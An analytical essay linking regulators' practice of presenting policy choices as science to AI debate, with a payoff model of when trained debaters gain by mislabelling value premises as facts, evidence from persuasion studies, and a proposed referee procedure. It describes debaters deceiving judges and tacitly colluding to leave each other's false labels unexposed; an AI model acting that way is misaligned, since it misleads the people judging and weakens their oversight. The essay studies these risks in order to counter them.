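In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected a limit that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had set on workers' exposure to benzene. OSHA had admitted that nobody could quantify the cancer risk precisely, but the Court's leading opinion required evidence that existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA afterwards produced precise estimates, knowing that they could vary a millionfold with the choice of model.

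Judges who insist on technical explanations are reluctant to examine them. In a 1983 case the Supreme Court said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Appeals judge David Bazelon admitted he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to tell whether the government's statistics were valid. But judges are more comfortable with policy, and they have overturned openly stated policy choices so unpredictably that scholars compare judicial review to a lottery. According to one study, the US road safety agency largely gave up making general rules for this reason and turned to recalling defective cars.

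An agency that admits the science is incomplete therefore risks losing for lack of evidence, and if it openly defends its decision as policy, it may face judges who prefer a different one. If it presents the same decision as a technical finding, it will probably win. Wagner concludes that the courts make the charade "almost obligatory", which is a little too strong, though her argument holds as long as candour is riskier. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington upheld an EPA rule on lead while recognising the policy judgments in it, and Wagner grants that nobody has established how much judicial review changes agencies' behaviour.

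The duty to consult the public also gives agencies a legal incentive to present policy as science. They must invite comments on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones, which is laborious. One EPA proposal about notifying the agency of new chemicals drew 192 commenters, who raised 400 separate issues. Dense technical language reduces the number of comments, because only groups that can afford scientists can respond.

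Politically, the agencies face a public that wants both near-perfect safety and a thriving economy, so an official who announces a trade-off between lives and jobs will anger somebody. Presenting the decision as a scientific finding may avoid that. The agencies also have an institutional incentive, because a technical justification discourages second-guessing by Congress, the White House and other departments. Costle said that numbers from scientists would "lend more credibility to the decision". Scientists benefit too, since the charade gives them influence over national policy, and perhaps research money, without the accountability of elected office. In Pielke's terms, these scientists are acting as issue advocates while presenting themselves as science arbiters.

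Wagner finds that an agency's opponents rarely point out its policy choices, even though industry and environmental groups employ lawyers and scientists who understand exactly where those choices lie. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, campaigned against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. It announced that Alar would cause 240 cancers per million children who ate average amounts of treated food. EPA's estimate was much lower, and an industry-funded group replied that there was no scientific evidence of harm. Neither the campaigners nor the industry told the public that the estimates differed mainly because they rested on different assumptions about how potent Alar was and how much fruit children ate.

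Ted Greenwood, a scholar of regulation, explains that a group that accuses an agency of having the wrong values will persuade only people who already share the group's values, while an accusation of incompetence gets everyone's attention. An AI debater may likewise choose not to expose its opponent's hidden value premises. If it thinks it can win on the science, it may prefer to respond with a value judgment of its own, also presented as science. The judge will then hear two confident scientific cases and no mention of values.

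### The reverse charade

*The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad 2003) accepts that the science charade exists and describes its opposite, in which agencies and others exaggerate the limits of science so that they can settle a question by policy. James Conrad was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical manufacturers, though he wrote in his own name. Manufacturers stand to gain whenever a measurement shows that a chemical is less dangerous than a cautious assumption implied, so his examples need checking, and some hold up better than others.

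In 2001, the consumer group Public Citizen published a report opposing the nomination of John Graham, a specialist in risk analysis, to run the White House office that reviews regulations. Public Citizen wrote that conclusions in risk management rest on policy values and categories that "have little to do with science". Deciding which risks to reduce does require values, but it also depends on how many people each risk harms, which is a factual question. Public Citizen presented a premise that mixes facts and values as almost entirely a value judgment.

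The best example from EPA's own practice is chloroform, which forms when waterworks chlorinate drinking water. In 1994 EPA proposed a health goal of zero. It had assumed, as it usually did for carcinogens, that risk is proportional to dose, so even a trace does some harm. Later studies indicated that chloroform causes cancer by killing cells that the body then replaces, so small enough doses might do no harm. By early 1998 EPA had accepted this explanation and was inviting comments on a goal of 0.3 milligrams per litre.

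At the end of the year EPA adopted a goal of zero anyway. It said that it believed the science behind the new approach was "well-founded", but that it wanted to consult its advisers further before departing from a long-held policy. A 1996 law required the agency to use the best available science, and in 2000 the appeals court in Washington overturned the goal for violating that law. EPA later drafted a goal of 0.07. The agency had already stated its view on the shape of the curve, which was a factual question, and it set that view aside in the name of policy.

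Conrad also counts EPA's refusal, applied across the agency in 2001, to consider company-funded tests on human volunteers. This example is weaker because EPA's stated reason was concern about the ethics of the tests. The agency presented that value premise as one, so it mislabelled nothing. The refusal did have a downside, and not only for industry. Researchers had found that 36% of the safety values EPA based on human data were stricter than animal data alone would have made them.

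Conrad then turns the charge on Wagner. She had written that the choice between the curves "cannot be resolved by science and thus must be determined by policy factors". He replies that research was already resolving it for some chemicals. Computer models can trace a substance through animal and human tissues, and scientists can check the models against measurements instead of assuming a fixed factor. Gene chips can show which genes respond to doses too low to cause visible damage.

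The charge is partly unfair, because she was careful in places to speak of "contemporary" science, and he concedes that many of these advances came after 1995. But the point behind it is his strongest. The effect of a low dose is a factual premise even when no experiment can test it yet. An experiment that is impossible this year may be possible in ten years, and people who have classified the question as policy may not notice when someone answers it.

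He also asks how Wagner can know that agencies regulate too few toxic substances if research reveals as little as she says. The objection is fair, because her article treats slow regulation as plainly harmful. Still, an agency can have good reason to suspect that a chemical is dangerous without being able to quantify the danger.

Wagner writes that the charade of passing policy off as science appears to pervade virtually every toxics rule since the late 1970s, and Conrad writes that EPA passes science off as policy about as often. Neither counted cases. Both rely on examples they chose, which establish that regulators do both but not how often.

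### Making courts check the label

The mildest remedy Wagner considers would have agencies calculate two limits for each substance, one using cautious assumptions at every step and one using lenient ones, and publish the economic consequences of both. The public would then see how much depended on policy, but not which steps in the reasoning involved policy, so an agency could still hide a particular choice.

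She prefers to amend the law that governs how courts review agencies. An agency would have to list every trans-scientific step, state the assumption it made at each one and give its reasons. Courts would strike down any rule if the agency had not clearly identified and explained its facts and policy judgments. If the agency had separated them properly, courts would defer heavily to its conclusions on both.

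This bargain needs both the threat of losing in court, which discourages agencies from hiding policy choices, and the promise of deference, which makes it safe to state them openly. If judges penalised mislabelling but kept second-guessing openly stated policy, agencies would have even more reason to hide it. The amendment would also change how watchdogs such as those in the Alar dispute behave, because they could defeat a rule by showing that it contained a hidden choice, without having to prove that the choice was unreasonable.

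Wagner admits that the judges are the weak point. They would need enough science to tell a trans-scientific question from a scientific one, and many say they lack it. She answers that the same few dozen questions recur in every assessment of cancer risk, and that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had already listed them in 1983. Congress could send all such cases to the appeals court in Washington and train its judges, of whom there were then eleven. This is plausible for toxic chemicals, but the judge of an AI debate may get a question about immigration one day and dam removal the next, with no such list to consult.

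Conrad calls the principle of separating science from policy elegant, "at least on its face", but worries about where the line will fall. Under Wagner's definition, a question is trans-scientific if scientists seriously disagree about it, even when they disagree about how to interpret existing data. The line therefore moves as scientists come to agree, and anyone who would rather treat a question as policy has a motive to prolong the disagreement. AI debaters disagree because the designer assigned them opposing sides, so their disagreement isn't evidence that experts are divided.

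She also argues that checking the separation of science from policy is largely value-neutral, so a judge's politics should not affect it. That was nearly true in the chloroform case, because EPA had acknowledged in writing that the science was well-founded. Without such an admission, a judge would have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a question settled. The answer depends partly on whether it is worse to abandon a protective assumption too early or too late.

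Wagner (2003), in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, comes close to conceding this. She describes regulation as zigzagging between science and policy. She grants that toxicologists are getting better at predicting the effects of low doses for some kinds of chemical, but maintains that in most cases regulators still have to make an extrapolation that nobody can verify. She adds that even choosing which studies to analyse mixes science with policy, so steps that looked purely scientific in 1995 no longer do.

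In the article, Wagner mainly criticizes US reforms that let outsiders challenge the quality of the research behind regulations. She sees little evidence that agencies often rely on unsound studies. She argues that the agencies' critics are really angry about a "rebuttal problem", which is that agencies have no clear policy on how much research it takes to displace a protective assumption. In its 1986 guidelines, EPA promised to consider evidence about how a chemical causes cancer, but didn't say how much evidence would be enough. If EPA had set a standard of proof before the chloroform studies came in, people could have argued openly about whether the standard was too cautious, and whether the studies met it would have been much closer to a question of fact.

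## What a debater gains by mislabelling

Wagner explained the science charade by what officials stand to gain and lose from it. AI debaters face similar incentives, although they don't have to weigh them, because training reinforces whatever wins. Whether training favors mislabelling depends on how much a false label helps when nobody notices it, how often somebody notices, and how much the debater loses when they do.

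### A model of the incentive

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a debater's case needs a premise that the judge might reject, such as "the town should accept a cancer risk of no more than 1 in a million". A debater that correctly labels this as a value premise wins with probability a. One that presents it as a scientific finding wins with probability b if nobody notices, and with probability a − c if the opponent challenges the label and the judge recognises it as false. Here c is the penalty for getting caught, and the detection rate, q, is the probability of getting caught before the verdict.

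A debater that mislabels the premise therefore wins with probability

(1 − q)b + q(a − c).

Mislabelling pays when this is greater than a, which simplifies to

(1 − q)(b − a) > qc.

The left side is the gain from a false label multiplied by the chance of getting away with it. The right side is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Solving for q shows that a debater benefits from mislabelling whenever the detection rate is below (b − a) ÷ (b − a + c).

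Suppose the debater wins 50% of the time if it labels the premise honestly (a = 0.5) and 70% of the time if it mislabels the premise and nobody notices (b = 0.7). The table shows how often the debater wins if it mislabels the premise. The honest win rate is 50% in every row.

| Detection rate | Wins if getting caught costs 20 points (c = 0.2) | Wins if getting caught costs nothing (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
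| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 38% | 54% |
| 100% | 30% | 50% |

With a penalty of 20 points, a debater gains on average by mislabelling as long as the judge catches it less than half the time. With no penalty, it gains unless detection is certain. A judge who imposes no penalty can still be behaving quite reasonably. When this judge notices that "the safe level is 0.5" contains a value premise, it corrects the label and then considers the premise as if the debater had stated it honestly. The debater ends up in the same position as if it had been honest.

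Designers can easily end up with c = 0 without choosing it. In experiments published in 2026, Carro and colleagues told each debater to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic and to remember that "winning the game is the primary objective". They forbade debaters to concede but gave them no rule about labelling premises. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) told debaters that they were arguing "over the veracity of factual claims" and should persuade the judge. Both sets of instructions suit the factual questions in those experiments. But a designer who reused the second set for a debate about what the town's limit should be would tell both debaters to treat a value choice as a matter of fact.

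A severe penalty cannot fully make up for poor detection. Even if getting caught meant certain defeat (c = 0.5), a debater in this example would still gain from mislabelling whenever the detection rate was below 29%.

Judges will also catch some false labels more often than others, and training will favour the ones they tend to miss. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the value premises hidden in the word "safe" but only 30% of those hidden in the choice of which harms to count. If debaters used both kinds equally often, the average detection rate would be 60%, and with a penalty of 20 points mislabelling would appear not to help them. But a debater that mislabelled only the choice of harms would win 58% of its debates, which a designer who measured only the average would miss.

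### Dismissing a fact as a value judgment

The same inequality applies when a debater dismisses an inconvenient fact as a value judgment. Here, a is the debater's probability of winning if it admits the fact and argues around it, and b is its probability of winning if the judge comes to see the fact as a matter of opinion and sets it aside.

Suppose the debater defending a limit of 5 micrograms would win 40% of the time if it admitted that the water causes ten cancers per million people at that limit. It would win 55% of the time if it persuaded the judge that the number of cancers "depends on how cautious you are", and 30% if the opponent exposed the dismissal. Then b − a is 0.15 and c is 0.1, so dismissing the fact raises the debater's chance of winning at any detection rate below 60%.

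A fact dismissed as a value judgment is probably easier to catch than a hidden value premise. A debater usually dismisses something its opponent has just presented, so the opponent has the evidence at hand and a strong reason to defend it. The opponent can expose a hidden value premise only after noticing something that nobody stated. Dismissal is safer for the debater when the evidence is uncertain, because the opponent must then convince the judge that a question can be factual even though nobody can answer it yet.

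### Whether sounding factual helps

Mislabelling a value premise as a fact can help a debater only if b exceeds a. For example, b would exceed a if a judge would defer to a risk limit that seemed to come from toxicologists but might question one that a debater openly argued for. Courts have deferred to agencies' technical findings in a similar way. No published experiment appears to have measured whether b exceeds a. Researchers would have to show judges the same premise, labelled as a value judgment in some debates and as a finding in others, and compare the verdicts. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from studies of persuasion.

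The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, who talked with AI models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Models given the basic instruction to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

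*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, describes another experiment in which a model became much less persuasive when researchers told it to make no factual claims. The commentary adds that facts are not the main way humans persuade each other, so an AI debater may have more to gain from sounding factual than a human advocate does.

These results are relevant to labelling because facts don't seem to persuade people only by being good reasons to change their minds. Accuracy mattered less than one would expect if they did. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. It became more persuasive, even though the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood didn't help in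 itself, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to supply facts. Persuasiveness seems to have depended on the number of factual-sounding claims, and a debater can add to that number without lying by stating its value premises as findings.

Training can produce the same tendency without any instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, it picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 options. On openly available models with ordinary conversational training, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had designed the predictor to do either. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their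 claims more accurate but did not reliably make the models more persuasive. Debate training is more like selecting replies with the predictor, because it also favours whatever persuades people.

Telling a debater to be truthful may not stop it from mislabelling. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that AI persuaders can spread inaccuracies even when explicitly told to remain truthful. A debater that followed the instruction could still pass off a value judgment as a fact, since every checkable part of "science shows the safe level is 0.5" is true.

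A second study from much the same group, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

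Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in that study, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, whereas the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false. If people seldom notice false claims on their own, they may be no better at noticing false labels, which a fact-checker would not flag.

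These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a debate judge, who decides immediately. Limits on length should help more, because a debater with 200 words can't overwhelm the judge with claims. But they do nothing to stop mislabelling, because "science shows" takes no more room than "we should accept".

### When an open appeal to values wins

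In *Leaders’ Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, however, people supported a policy more when a leader justified it by moral values than by practical costs and benefits. They seem to have thought better of the leader's character, which may matter less when the speaker is an AI system that has to defend whatever side it receives. *Changing Americans’ Attitudes about Immigration* reports three experiments with 4,616 people, in which an argument from loyalty to one's own group increased support for legal immigration even without supporting information. But the argument was not purely moral, because it stressed that immigrants are critical to America's economic strength, which evidence could test.

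In the 2026 persuasion study, too, the human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions did about as well as those who relied on facts. If an honest appeal to values works better than a science label for some premises, then b is less than a, and a debater gains nothing by mislabelling those premises, whatever the detection rate. A designer should therefore not assume that debaters will always want to pass values off as facts.

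The gain from mislabelling may depend on whether the judge shares the value. In the experiment by Elliott and colleagues in which the invented scientist, Dr Spence, recommended a policy on BPA, Spence named either public health or economic growth as a priority, or named none. Readers who shared the named priority rated Spence about as highly as if Spence had named none. When Spence named the priority opposite to the reader's, the rating fell by 0.67 to 0.91 points on the seven-point scale in three of four comparisons. The groups were small, and Hicks and Lobato found no effect of shared values when they repeated the companion experiment, in which Spence only reported on the science. If the pattern is real, debaters have the most to gain from hiding a value premise when the judge would reject it.

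### A rough estimate from a real debate

The detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues come closer to the setting that matters, because each reader heard two sides and chose between them. Rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points in these debates. Of the four devices, needless jargon is most like a science label, since technical language can make a claim sound expert without adding evidence. Jargon alone moved verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 17.8, so it may have had no effect. None of the other devices had a statistically significant effect on its own either. Each reader judged only one debate, so there were too few readers per device to tell whether any single device worked.

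The researchers also discarded any altered debate that failed to sway at least one of six AI judges. This probably makes the devices look stronger than ordinary rhetoric. But training also weeds out arguments that fail to sway the judge, so the remaining debates may fairly represent how a trained debater would argue.

After giving their verdicts, the readers said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. About 30% identified the side that had used the device, and they had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. These figures can serve as rough stand-ins for the terms of the payoff model:

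- The researchers gave the devices to both sides equally often, so a side without one would win about half the time on average, and a is 0.5.
- Readers who missed the device chose that side 63% of the time, so b is 0.63.
- Readers who spotted it chose that side 48% of the time, so c is only 0.02.
- The detection rate, q, is 0.3.

On these figures, a debater who uses a device wins 58.5% of debates instead of 50%, and would still gain from it at any detection rate below about 87%. Readers who spotted the device treated the side that used it almost as if it had argued plainly, much like the judge who merely corrects a label. Noticing may have even less effect than the figures suggest, because readers who had already decided against a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

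The debates in that study were about who committed a crime, which is purely a question of fact, and the devices studied were not false labels. The estimate therefore shows what the payoffs can look like when real people judge a debate, but a designer can't use it to predict the payoffs from hiding a value premise.

### Whether opponents will police each other

The persuaders in both of Hackenburg's studies faced no opponent. Liu and colleagues included one, but when they added a device to one side's speeches, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the device. In a real debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to respond. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on this incentive, and it is the best reason to think that mislabelling will fail.

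In the payoff model, the opponent has a strong incentive to expose a false label. In the example with a penalty of 20 points, the opponent wins 30% of the time if the false label goes unnoticed and 70% if the judge recognises it. The opponent therefore gains 40 points from exposure, twice what the debater stood to gain from the label. In general, the opponent stands to gain b − a + c from exposure, while the debater stood to gain b − a. So unless getting caught helps a debater, its opponent has at least as much to gain from exposing a false label as the debater had from using it. If opponents exposed every false label and judges always agreed with them, debaters would never gain by mislabelling.

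But detection depends on more than the opponent's motive. The opponent has to make the challenge, and the judge has to accept it. If each happens 70% of the time, the detection rate is 49%, and the debater in the example still gains slightly on average by mislabelling.

A challenge also uses up words that the opponent could use for something else. "Science shows the safe level is 0.5" takes seven words, and explaining why "safe" contains a value premise takes many more. If the judge has only a 10% chance of following the explanation, the challenge is worth 4 points on average, and an opponent with a fresh argument worth 5 points should use that instead. Judges who are poor at recognising labels therefore lower the detection rate in two ways, because they miss false labels themselves and give opponents less reason to point them out.

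A debater can also gain by waiting until the last speech to mislabel a premise, because no opponent can then challenge the label. Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the final speeches, but a similar rule would not prevent this, because a debater can relabel an old premise without adding evidence.

The problem is more serious when both debaters rely on the same hidden value judgment. Suppose the debaters in the water case disagree about toxicology. One says that each microgram adds a risk of 2 in a million and defends a limit of 0.5 micrograms. The other says that each adds 4 in a million and defends a limit of 0.25. Both limits follow only if the town should accept a risk of at most 1 in a million, and both debaters call this figure "the scientific standard for safety". Neither can expose the value premise without undermining its own limit as much as its opponent's. The judge may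 therefore settle the toxicology correctly without learning that the town has to choose how much risk to accept.

AI debaters may share many of the values that their arguments assume. Before staging their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues asked four models from three companies each question several times, in different wordings. They kept the questions that every model answered consistently and sorted the dilemmas by which moral rules were in conflict. For example, whenever keeping the law conflicted with keeping a promise, the models put the law first. If a debater's argument depended on that ranking without stating it, an opponent drawn from the same four models might well not challenge the ranking. Two copies of one model would presumably share even more values.

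An opponent that does attack a value it shares may still fail. All four models in the study were more likely to win when they defended the answer they had given beforehand than when they defended the opposite. However, another AI model that compared their arguments in pairs rated those against the earlier answer as clearer and more relevant, and as containing more attacks and more evidence.

The models may have won less often with these arguments because of the judge's own views. The judge was also an AI model, and it chose the same answer to a given dilemma about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. It may have agreed with the debaters' earlier answers from the start. Those answers may also have been easier to defend. On either explanation, a debater is unlikely to win by attacking a value that its opponent and the judge share. A judge with different values might be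 more receptive, but Carro and colleagues used only this one. They also did not record whether any debater challenged how another had labelled a premise.

Debaters may also keep quiet because both have something to hide, as the two sides in the Alar dispute did. Suppose each debater has mislabelled one premise, and the effects cancel out, so each wins half the time. If one exposes the other and gets no answer, its chance of winning rises to 90% in this example. If the other exposes it in return, both are back at 50%. A debater that expects retaliation therefore gains nothing by starting, and would use up part of its word limit. The designer could not detect the problem from win rates, because each side would still win half its debates while the judge heard two value choices presented as science.

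In a strictly zero-sum debate, exposing mislabels can't leave both debaters worse off, because one of them has to win. If the rewards aren't strictly zero-sum, for example because the judge may reject both cases or the designer deducts points for every exposed mislabel, accusing each other could leave both worse off, and training could teach them not to challenge each other's labels. A designer who penalises mislabelling therefore has to make sure that a debater gains more by exposing its opponent than it loses when the opponent retaliates.

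## Agreeing on a list of factual claims before the debate

Debaters may leave each other's false labels unchallenged, because a challenge uses up words, invites retaliation or damages both cases. A designer can make challenges easier by having a neutral referee list, before the debate, which factual claims the two sides accept and which they dispute. The idea comes from the science court, a procedure that American scientists planned in the 1970s but never tried at full scale.

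### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in 1967. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the proposal to Kantrowitz's concern about "mixed decisions", which depend partly on unsettled science and partly on politics or morals. Kantrowitz wanted to isolate the scientific question from the political or moral ones, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the findings. He added cross-examination in 1975, and journalists soon called the result the science court.

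A task force under President Gerald Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz, published a fuller plan in 1976. Experts on each side would argue in public and question each other's evidence before a panel of scientists. The panel would come from neighbouring fields, so that its members could follow the evidence but would not already have taken a side. They would rule only on facts. In a dispute over nuclear power, for example, they could estimate how many cancers a dose of radiation might cause, but not decide how many would be acceptable in exchange for the electricity. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes the task force as having "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". The task force hoped only to give urgent decisions a defensible technical basis.

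The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had independently thought of a similar procedure, also sat on the task force. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) considers the task force's most important addition to be a step before the hearing. A referee would ask both sides for their factual claims, find out which ones they agreed on, and try to settle disputes over wording. Policymakers would then have a list of agreed facts even if the hearing never took place.

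About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in September 1976, and by the following January the leaders of major scientific societies had endorsed a trial run. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, and the plan lapsed. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part.

### A referee in the power-line dispute

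Mazur was unsure that a referee could do this job, since opposing experts are often hostile and the referee has no power to make them cooperate. He tried it himself in a dispute over very high-voltage power lines in upstate New York, and describes the attempt in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter written with Marino and Becker. Residents objected to the lines for many reasons, including the forced purchase of farmland. The technical question was whether the lines' electromagnetic fields would harm people.

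Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, were the leading scientific critics of the lines. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who thought the fields were not hazardous, asking everyone to help draw up a list of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker sent one. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
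3. Nobody can show that any effect likely to occur is harmless.

Most of the other experts called the list vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and "likely" had no threshold. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that the fields could never affect anyone in any way, and to refute the third, that the fields posed no hazard at all.

Mazur passed these criticisms on, and Marino and Becker rewrote the list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line, of a design that state regulators were then considering, would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in four ways.

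| Group of effects | Examples of what researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Growth | Changes in height and weight |
| Biological stress | Stress hormones, blood proteins, white blood cells, blood pressure, digestive and cardiovascular disease |
| Nervous system and heart | Brain and heart recordings, hormones from nerve cells, adaptation to changes in blood volume |
| Behaviour | Decision-making, learning, activity, reaction time, short-term memory, coordination |

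Researchers could refute this version by comparing exposed and unexposed people and finding no more difference than chance would produce. Two of the four experts found it specific enough to say they disagreed with it. A third still thought it "almost impossible to judge", and the fourth did not comment. The third expert noticed that the measures were only examples, so Marino and Becker could answer any negative study by proposing new ones. He asked for a complete list of measures, and for the strength of the field and the length of exposure.

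Even a complete list would have left a risk of false positives. The revised version lists about 18 measures. If researchers tested each at the usual 5% significance level, and the measures were independent, a harmless line would still produce at least one "significant" difference about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The two sides would also have had to agree on how many differences counted, and in which direction, since people can differ without being worse off.

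The exchange did clear up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one of the other experts denied that effects were possible, so they started with that claim. The expert told Mazur that this was not so. The two sides had been opponents for three years and had testified in the same hearings, but they had never compared their positions point by point.

Mazur could not persuade the four experts to go further and take part in a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", another feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credence, and another worried that it might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. They also had little to gain. In every small trial of the procedure that Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted to appear, while the winning side had to be prodded.

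This was a single dispute, conducted by post. Mazur wrote it up with two of the participants, although he says he acted independently of them at the time. The dispute is good evidence that hostile experts can turn an untestable list of claims into a mostly testable one, but nobody measured whether the revised list helped anyone reach a better decision.

### Claims worded so that nobody can refute them

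In Mazur's view, Marino and Becker's first list was typical of heated disputes, in which advocates tend to word factual claims so that they run little risk of being wrong. His example is a scientist who opposed supersonic airliners and wanted a science court to consider whether there had been enough evidence in 1971 to establish "probable cause" that their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". The claim looks precise because it also specifies the tonnage of exhaust and the altitude. But "probable cause" has no clear threshold, and any reduction, however tiny, fits "up to 20 percent". To refute the claim, an opponent would have to prove that the aircraft would have no effect on ozone.

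Claims that something has no effect are hard to prove, even when they are worded well. Suppose someone alleges that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Defenders of apple juice can test for one disease after another, but they can say only that they have found no harm so far. The judges of a science court could not reject the allegation outright, and their report might make people suspicious of apple juice for no reason.

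More precise wording helps, but it can also mislead. A debater might claim that radiation causes "significantly more" colon cancers, where "significantly" has an exact statistical meaning, usually a p-value below 0.05. A study with a p-value of 0.06 would count against the claim, even though it suggests that the radiation did cause cancers.

In their chapter with Mazur, Marino and Becker generally do not treat such wording as a deliberate trick. Experts naturally become defensive under attack, especially if they have few resources and are challenging an established position. An AI debater may pick up the same habit without feeling any pressure. If judges give "this chemical may harm some children" as much weight as a claim that could turn out to be false, training will favour wording that is harder to disprove. A referee can counter this by asking the debater to name a result that would prove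 the claim wrong.

### Whether facts and values can be separated

Many critics thought the science court would fail at its first step. According to Jurs, Earl Callen argued in 1976 that nobody could separate the facts from the other issues so easily, and Barry Casper added that choosing which questions are significant already involves political and value judgments. A 1993 US government report on regulation dismissed the science court largely for this reason.

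Mazur calls the objection "a red herring". He grants that all human discourse involves some evaluation, but says a referee needs to remove only blatant policy values, those that lead people who favour different policies to report different facts. The wording can keep values that all the contending groups share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision. He and Kantrowitz had by then run or observed small trials on power lines, the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York and the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Keeping policy out of the factual questions caused no serious trouble in any of them. Kantrowitz (1995) makes a similar point in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, writing that "you can better separate facts and values if you try".

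Mazur's answer works against the general claim that facts and values can't be separated. It works less well against the argument about standards of proof that Cranor makes in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (1993). Research scientists demand strong evidence before they accept that a chemical causes cancer, because they mainly want to avoid false alarms, while public health officials may worry more about missing a real danger. So the same studies can justify both a scientist who says the link is "not established" and an official who restricts the chemical. Cranor compares this to the insanity defence, where the same evidence can produce different verdicts depending on which side has to prove its case and how strong the proof must be.

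A science court that applied the standards of research could thus accurately report that nobody had established that a chemical causes cancer in humans. The public might take this to mean that the chemical is safe, which would usually help opponents of regulation. The value premise is hard to see, but it is contested and can change the decision, so by Mazur's own test the referee should remove it.

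The referee can usually keep value judgments out of the list by asking for a study's result instead of a verdict on it. In the town with the contaminated water, "the studies do not prove a risk" would become "the best estimate is 2 extra cancers per million people for each microgram per litre, and the studies are consistent with anything from 0 to 4". The debaters can then argue openly about whether that is enough to act on. Cranor warns that a report without any policy judgments may be unintelligible to most people, or may contain little more than counts of tumours in rats. The referee can therefore allow more useful claims that state their assumptions, such as "if risk is proportional to dose, water at 5 micrograms per litre adds 10 cancers per million people".

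Facts alone may still be of little use to whoever has to decide. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened three scientists as judges to review the sweetener aspartame. They identified the scientific disagreements fairly well and recommended more tests, but the FDA approved some uses without waiting. A panel on sulfites, which stop food from discolouring, instead held an open meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists. It changed its mind about relying on warning labels and recommended banning some uses, and the FDA agreed. Jasanoff concludes that negotiation works better than confrontation. Two cases cannot establish that, particularly as doctors had already linked sulfites to several deaths. But the sulfites panel did discuss whom to protect and what to give up to protect them, and an AI debate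 must also leave room for those questions once the list of facts is complete.

### A list for AI debaters

Nobody appears to have tested a list like Mazur's in an AI debate, but a designer could adapt his procedure as follows:

1. Each debater submits the factual claims its case depends on, with its evidence, and separately states its value premises.
2. The referee, a third AI system with no stake in the verdict, sends each list to the other debater and returns both the opponent's objections and its own.
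3. Both debaters revise their claims, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The referee gives the judge the claims that both sides accept, the claims they still dispute and the value premises.
5. During the debate, both sides must keep to the agreed wording.

In the water case, the first two rows below correct the false labels from the original argument. The third adds an invented claim about cost.

| A debater submits | Objection | Agreed wording |
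|---|---|---|
| "Science shows the safe level is 0.5." | "Safe" hides a choice about how much risk to accept. | Drinking water at 0.5 micrograms per litre for life adds a cancer risk of 1 in a million. |
| "How many cancers a limit of 5 would cause depends on how cautious you are." | The number depends on the chemical and the dose. | Drinking water at 5 micrograms per litre for life adds a cancer risk of 10 in a million. |
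| "A limit of 0.5 could cost households up to $300 a year." | Any cost below $300 would fit. | A limit of 0.5 would cost the average household between $200 and $300 a year. |

The first debater's remaining premise, that the town should accept a risk of no more than 1 in a million, goes on the list of value premises. There is no limit on how forcefully the debater can argue for it.

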